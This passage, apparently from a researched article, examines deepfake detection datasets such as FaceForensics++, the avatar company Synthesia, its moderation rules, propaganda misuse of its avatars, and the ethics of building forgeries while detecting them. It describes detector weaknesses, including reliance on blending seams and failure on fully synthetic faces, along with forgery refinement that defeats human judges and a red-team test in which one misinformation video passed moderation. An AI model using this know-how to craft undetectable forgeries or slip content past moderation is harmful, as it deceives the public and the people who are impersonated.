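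The follow-up study also shows that such detectors use blending seams as an important clue, though not the only one. All four programs in FaceForensics++ blend an altered face into a real frame, which leaves a faint seam. The researchers made test images by blending real faces with slightly changed copies of themselves, without using a deepfake program. GenD, trained on FaceForensics++, separated these from untouched images with an average AUC of 0.98. When the researchers added such blends to the training data and labelled them "real", GenD's average AUC on other datasets fell from 0.89 to 0.83.

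This explains both the success of FaceForensics++ as training data and its limits. Most academic datasets still consist of pasted faces, so a detector that finds seams does well on them. Its scores there may be a poor guide to how well it detects deepfakes in circulation. FTCN and Styleflow, which were also trained on FaceForensics++ in their original studies, did well on academic datasets but no better than guessing on Deepfake-Eval-2024. GenD's 14 test sets did not include that dataset.

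Newer test sets are not necessarily better measures either. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) added only a simple classifier to an unchanged general-purpose image network. This reached an AUC of 0.80 on Celeb-DF++, close to the 0.83 of the best specialised detector. They conclude that high scores on such tests need not reflect any skill specific to forgeries, although a general-purpose network may itself pick up traces such as seams.

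The weakness is clearest on fully synthetic faces, which have no seam to detect. On these, one version of GenD had an AUC of 0.24, meaning it usually rated a fake as more genuine than a real photograph. FaceForensics++ contains no such faces. Yermakov and colleagues now want researchers to stop training on FaceForensics++ alone and to build test sets of fully synthetic faces.

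## Synthesia and the dispute over making synthetic video while detecting it

While Nießner's lab was collecting forgeries to train detectors, he was also helping to build Synthesia, a company that sells synthetic video. He co-founded it in 2017, a year before the lab's first dataset of altered faces, with Victor Riparbelli, Steffen Tjerrild and Lourdes Agapito, a computer vision researcher at University College London. According to Computer Vision News' *Synthesia with Matthias Nießner* (2022), Riparbelli, who is chief executive, and Tjerrild essentially run the company, while Nießner brings the academic side.

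Synthesia's customers type a script and choose an avatar, a lifelike presenter that speaks the text on video. The company offers more than 240 ready-made avatars and 160 languages, and customers can also have avatars made of themselves. It aims mainly at staff training, sales and internal announcements. heise online's *Synthesia*, an account of a visit to the London office, reported that the cheapest subscription cost 20 euros a month and that 36 minutes of video a year were free.

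Investors valued Synthesia at more than $1 billion in 2023 (TUM, 2023) and at $2.1 billion in January 2025. A year later, Google's venture fund led a round that raised another $200 million at a valuation of $4 billion (Voica, 2026, *Synthesia raises $200 million Series E at $4 billion valuation*). That valuation rests on expected growth. Synthesia's revenue nearly doubled to $113.2 million in 2025, but it lost $69.9 million before tax (Telecompaper, *Synthesia revenue grows 94% to USD 113.2 million in 2025*).

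### Links between the lab and the company

TUM and the Niessner Lab both call Synthesia a spin-off. Nießner kept his professorship after founding the company, and an undated biography, GRIP's *Photo-realistic AI Avatars*, calls him "co-founder and director". In August 2026, MCML's *Matthias Nießner Featured in Augsburger Allgemeine on Europe's AI Hub* (2026) still described him as a principal investigator and as Synthesia's co-founder. Tech.eu's *We are where ChatGPT was five years ago* (2026) reports that he took leave from running the TUM lab to launch SpAItial, a company that generates 3D worlds from text and images. He was its chief executive in April 2026, according to the same article.

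The lab and the company also have similar aims. In 2022 Nießner told Computer Vision News that he was excited by capturing reality and synthesising it photorealistically, which was "not so different from Synthesia's vision". By then the company had hired three interns, was funding PhD students and planned to publish at academic conferences. Synthesia has since released a research dataset, Actors HQ.

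None of this shows that Synthesia's avatars run on Face2Face or that the company paid for the lab's detection research. Google, which helped fund that research, later invested in Synthesia through its venture fund, but this is not evidence that either decision influenced the other.

### Rules on consent and content

Face2Face could alter the face of anyone who appeared in a suitable YouTube clip. Synthesia's founders instead adopted a rule that the company makes no copy of a person without that person's consent, which it told Ofcom, the British communications regulator, must be explicit and recorded. "It is impossible today to go in and take a YouTube video" and clone someone, Riparbelli told Fortune (2024). The rule covers the finished avatar. According to its *AI Governance Practices*, Synthesia trains its software on "performances made public" as well as material from paid actors and licensed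 recordings.

The founders' other main rule was to check content before generating a video. Software and human moderators review what the customer wants to make, and the company can refuse to generate it. The strictest limits apply to stock avatars, the ready-made presenters that any customer can use. Customers may not use them for political opinion, and only some business customers may use them for news. Synthesia also forbids customers from having stock avatars express personal preferences or experiences as their own, or using them to represent a real employee without disclosure.

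According to Synthesia's *Navigating the complexities of content moderation* (2024), two outside specialists spent a month in 2024 trying to get harmful videos past these checks. Synthesia blocked their polarising political news and their promotions for dubious cryptocurrencies. One slightly altered video with COVID-19 misinformation got through because a moderator mistakenly approved it after the software had flagged it. The company chose the testers and did not publish the number of attempts, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the result.

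Two years later Synthesia relaxed its enforcement. Voica (2026) writes in *New security, privacy, and product policy updates for Synthesia 3.0* that the company's filters had blocked too many harmless videos. Customers could previously lose a rejected video altogether, but now they can edit and resubmit it. This helps people who made an honest mistake, but it also makes it easier to find acceptable wording by trial and error, a tactic that TUM guards against in its hidden test.

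Customers can now also design avatars of people who do not exist. The company still prohibits avatars of celebrities, public figures and dead people, but it relies partly on the suppliers of its image models to block unauthorised likenesses.

Since July 2026, large customers have been able to place live avatars on their own websites and connect them to a language model of their choice, according to Synthesia's *Interactive Avatar API*. A live conversation has no finished script for a moderator to approve, so any check on the words has to happen while the avatar is speaking.

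With limited exceptions, the EU's AI Act requires organisations and professionals who make deepfakes with AI to disclose that they are artificial. Synthesia leaves much of this disclosure to its customers. Free videos carry a watermark, but paying customers decide whether to add a visible or audible marker.

### Avatars in political propaganda

In late 2022 Graphika, a firm that analyses social media, found a pro-Chinese network promoting videos from a fictitious broadcaster called Wolf News. Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It* describes this as the first time the firm had seen a state-aligned operation promote video of AI-generated people. Graphika's researchers initially thought the two presenters were paid actors. The presenters were stock avatars that Synthesia listed on its website as "Anna" and "Jason", according to The Record's *Deepfake news anchors spread Chinese propaganda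 on social media*.

Synthesia's terms already prohibited political content, but only four people were monitoring for violations. Riparbelli took full responsibility for the lapse, and the company banned the customers behind Wolf News, according to Popular Science's *This fictitious news show is entirely produced by AI and deepfakes*. The videos appear to have reached few people. When shown one of them, Riparbelli said it was "very difficult to ascertain that this is misinformation", Semafor reported.

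Similar videos appeared in Venezuela in early 2023. A supposed English-language channel, House of News, used two Synthesia avatars with American accents to present false stories that favoured Nicolás Maduro's government. One avatar said that Venezuelans did not feel there was any opposition to the government. YouTube suspended House of News and four other accounts, according to The Irish Times (2023).

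Synthesia later tightened its rules on political and news-like content in response to Graphika's findings. By 2024 it had assigned a tenth of its staff to safety work.

These cases expose a gap in the consent rule, because the actors had agreed to become avatars but other people wrote the words. Futurism's *People will think I am involved in the coup* reports that Mark Torres, a London creative director who had modelled for Synthesia, told the Guardian "I'm in shock" after seeing his likeness in propaganda. A forgery detector would not close the gap, since at best it could establish that the presenter was synthetic, which is equally true of a Synthesia video about fire safety. Wolf News was deceptive because of its script and the pretence that a real broadcaster had produced it.

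### What making fakes contributes to detection

Anyone with a forgery program can produce as many labelled examples as computing time allows. In 2018 Nießner's team ran Face2Face on 1,004 YouTube videos to build the forerunner of FaceForensics++. The dataset contained more than half a million altered images, at least ten times as much material as any earlier collection of manipulated videos.

Because the team had the original of every fake, it could also mark exactly which pixels had changed. It used these marks to train XceptionNet to find the altered part of a picture. The network examined one square of 128 by 128 pixels at a time and estimated the probability that its centre was fake. It then moved 16 pixels and repeated this, building a map of the suspicious areas. For training, the team took three squares from each frame: one from the face, one from the background and one from the border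 between them. With strong compression, two rival programs produced useless maps. XceptionNet's maps were rough but still located the altered face in most cases.

Making fakes also helped the lab detect them. The lab used the face tracker from Face2Face to locate the face in each picture, and cropping the picture to the face greatly improved the detector's accuracy.

This is a good reason to run forgery programs, but a weaker reason to invent them. The team could mark the changed pixels by comparing any fake with its original, no matter who wrote the program that made it. Two of the four methods in FaceForensics++ came from outside the lab, and the team used them to produce training data just as well.

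The case for inventing new methods depends on how soon other researchers can train detectors on them. The lab published NeuralTextures, its newer reenactment method, in 2019 and added examples to FaceForensics++ the same year, so others could start training almost at once. If an outsider had developed the method privately, researchers would first have had to discover it and then collect its output. Detectors often fail on methods missing from their training data, so even a short head start is valuable.

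Thies and colleagues offered another justification in 2019. They hoped their many demonstrations would "teach people to think more critical" about video, especially when its origin is unknown. This is plausible, but they did not measure whether audiences became better at judging videos. A demonstration might instead make people distrust everything, including genuine recordings. The team had warned in 2018 that easy face editing could undermine trust in all digital communication.

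### The experiment that improved the forgeries

The 2018 dataset was not only for detection. The team also used it to make Face2Face's forgeries more convincing.

This required examples of what a perfect forgery would look like. Face2Face produced them by transferring a person's expressions back onto the same video. The output should be identical to the original, so any difference is an error that a neural network can learn to correct.

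The team used an autoencoder that takes in a face 128 pixels square and returns an improved version. They first trained the network to reproduce 3.31 million ordinary photographs of faces, then trained it on 368,135 of the Face2Face images to make its output as close as possible to the real frames. When they applied it to ordinary forgeries, in which the expressions came from someone else, the network smoothed the joins around the chin, cheeks and nose and corrected errors in the lighting.

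Fourteen computer science students not involved in the project then judged images as real or fake, seeing each for three seconds. Half the images were real. The team also trained XceptionNet separately on the original and the refined forgeries. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the three quality levels later used in FaceForensics++.

| Who judged the images | Forgeries | Raw | HQ | LQ |
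|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Original Face2Face output | 68.7 | 62.0 | 50.0 |
| Students | Refined | 60.6 | 51.3 | 48.9 |
| XceptionNet | Original Face2Face output | 99.4 | 96.2 | 84.6 |
| XceptionNet | Refined | 99.2 | 96.1 | 81.0 |

On HQ images, refinement reduced the students' accuracy from moderate to little better than guessing. XceptionNet's accuracy barely fell on HQ images and dropped 3.6 percentage points on LQ images. The human sample was small, but the contrast is large enough to support the team's conclusion that a forgery's appearance is a poor guide to how easily a program can detect it.

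XceptionNet had trained on refined forgeries before the team tested it on them, so the result is less reassuring than it looks. If someone refined fakes in secret, a detector could not have trained on them, so a more realistic test would use a detector trained only on the original forgeries. The team did not report how such a detector performed on the refined ones.

The team defended combining tampering and detection as essential for building robust detectors that also work on new forgeries. It acknowledged that such a large dataset would also help people design better ways to evade detection, and it proposed the dataset as a benchmark for producing forgeries indistinguishable from real images. A year later, the public benchmark for FaceForensics++ ranked only detectors.

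### The case against doing both

Publishing a forgery method makes it available to people who have no interest in detection. The original Face2Face paper of 2016 had no section on misuse. In the 2019 version, Thies and colleagues included one, warning that combining Face2Face with an imitated or synthetic voice could produce videos that defame people or spread false news. They noted that film studios had been making convincing synthetic images for more than 30 years, but this had required experts and a great deal of time. Face2Face made video editing "accessible to non-experts" on an ordinary computer.

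That comparison with film supports the objection more than it answers it, because Face2Face's contribution was to remove the cost and skill that had limited such forgeries. The lab restricts access to the FaceForensics++ videos, but it published Face2Face's main equations, the weights of its error terms and many of its solver settings. A capable programmer could have rebuilt much of the method without the dataset.

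The effect of publishing the lab's research depended on the kind of forgery. DeepFakes spread without the lab's help, so withholding its work would not have stopped face swaps. The same cannot be said of live reenactment from ordinary video, which Thies and colleagues were the first to achieve. The lab's methods also produced the fakes that participants in the FaceForensics++ study found hardest to spot.

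The 2019 article called for "sophisticated fraud detection and watermarking algorithms". Progress on both has been uneven. A new forgery method can be used as soon as it works, while detectors still have to catch up with each one. Nießner's own company lets paying customers omit watermarks.

Raza's criticism of FaceForensics++ suggests that a lab that makes its own test material may also influence which dangers other researchers study. Nießner's lab had tools for altering faces in video, so it built a dataset of such videos. Much later research kept to the same kind of forgery, though many researchers elsewhere also chose that focus.

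Nießner has gained academic recognition from both forgery and detection, and he co-founded Synthesia, whose product depends on synthetic video being realistic and socially acceptable. The 2019 Face2Face article recommends the technique for dubbing films into other languages, and Synthesia now sells AI dubbing. The article lists Nießner's affiliation as TUM and does not mention Synthesia, which he had co-founded two years earlier.

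Nießner's role in a company selling synthetic video was relevant to readers of the 2019 article, who were weighing his views on the technology's uses and dangers. That role does not prove that the research was distorted. The FaceForensics++ team published results showing that people struggled most with the lab's own forgeries, and it ran a hidden test on which outsiders beat its detector by a wide margin.
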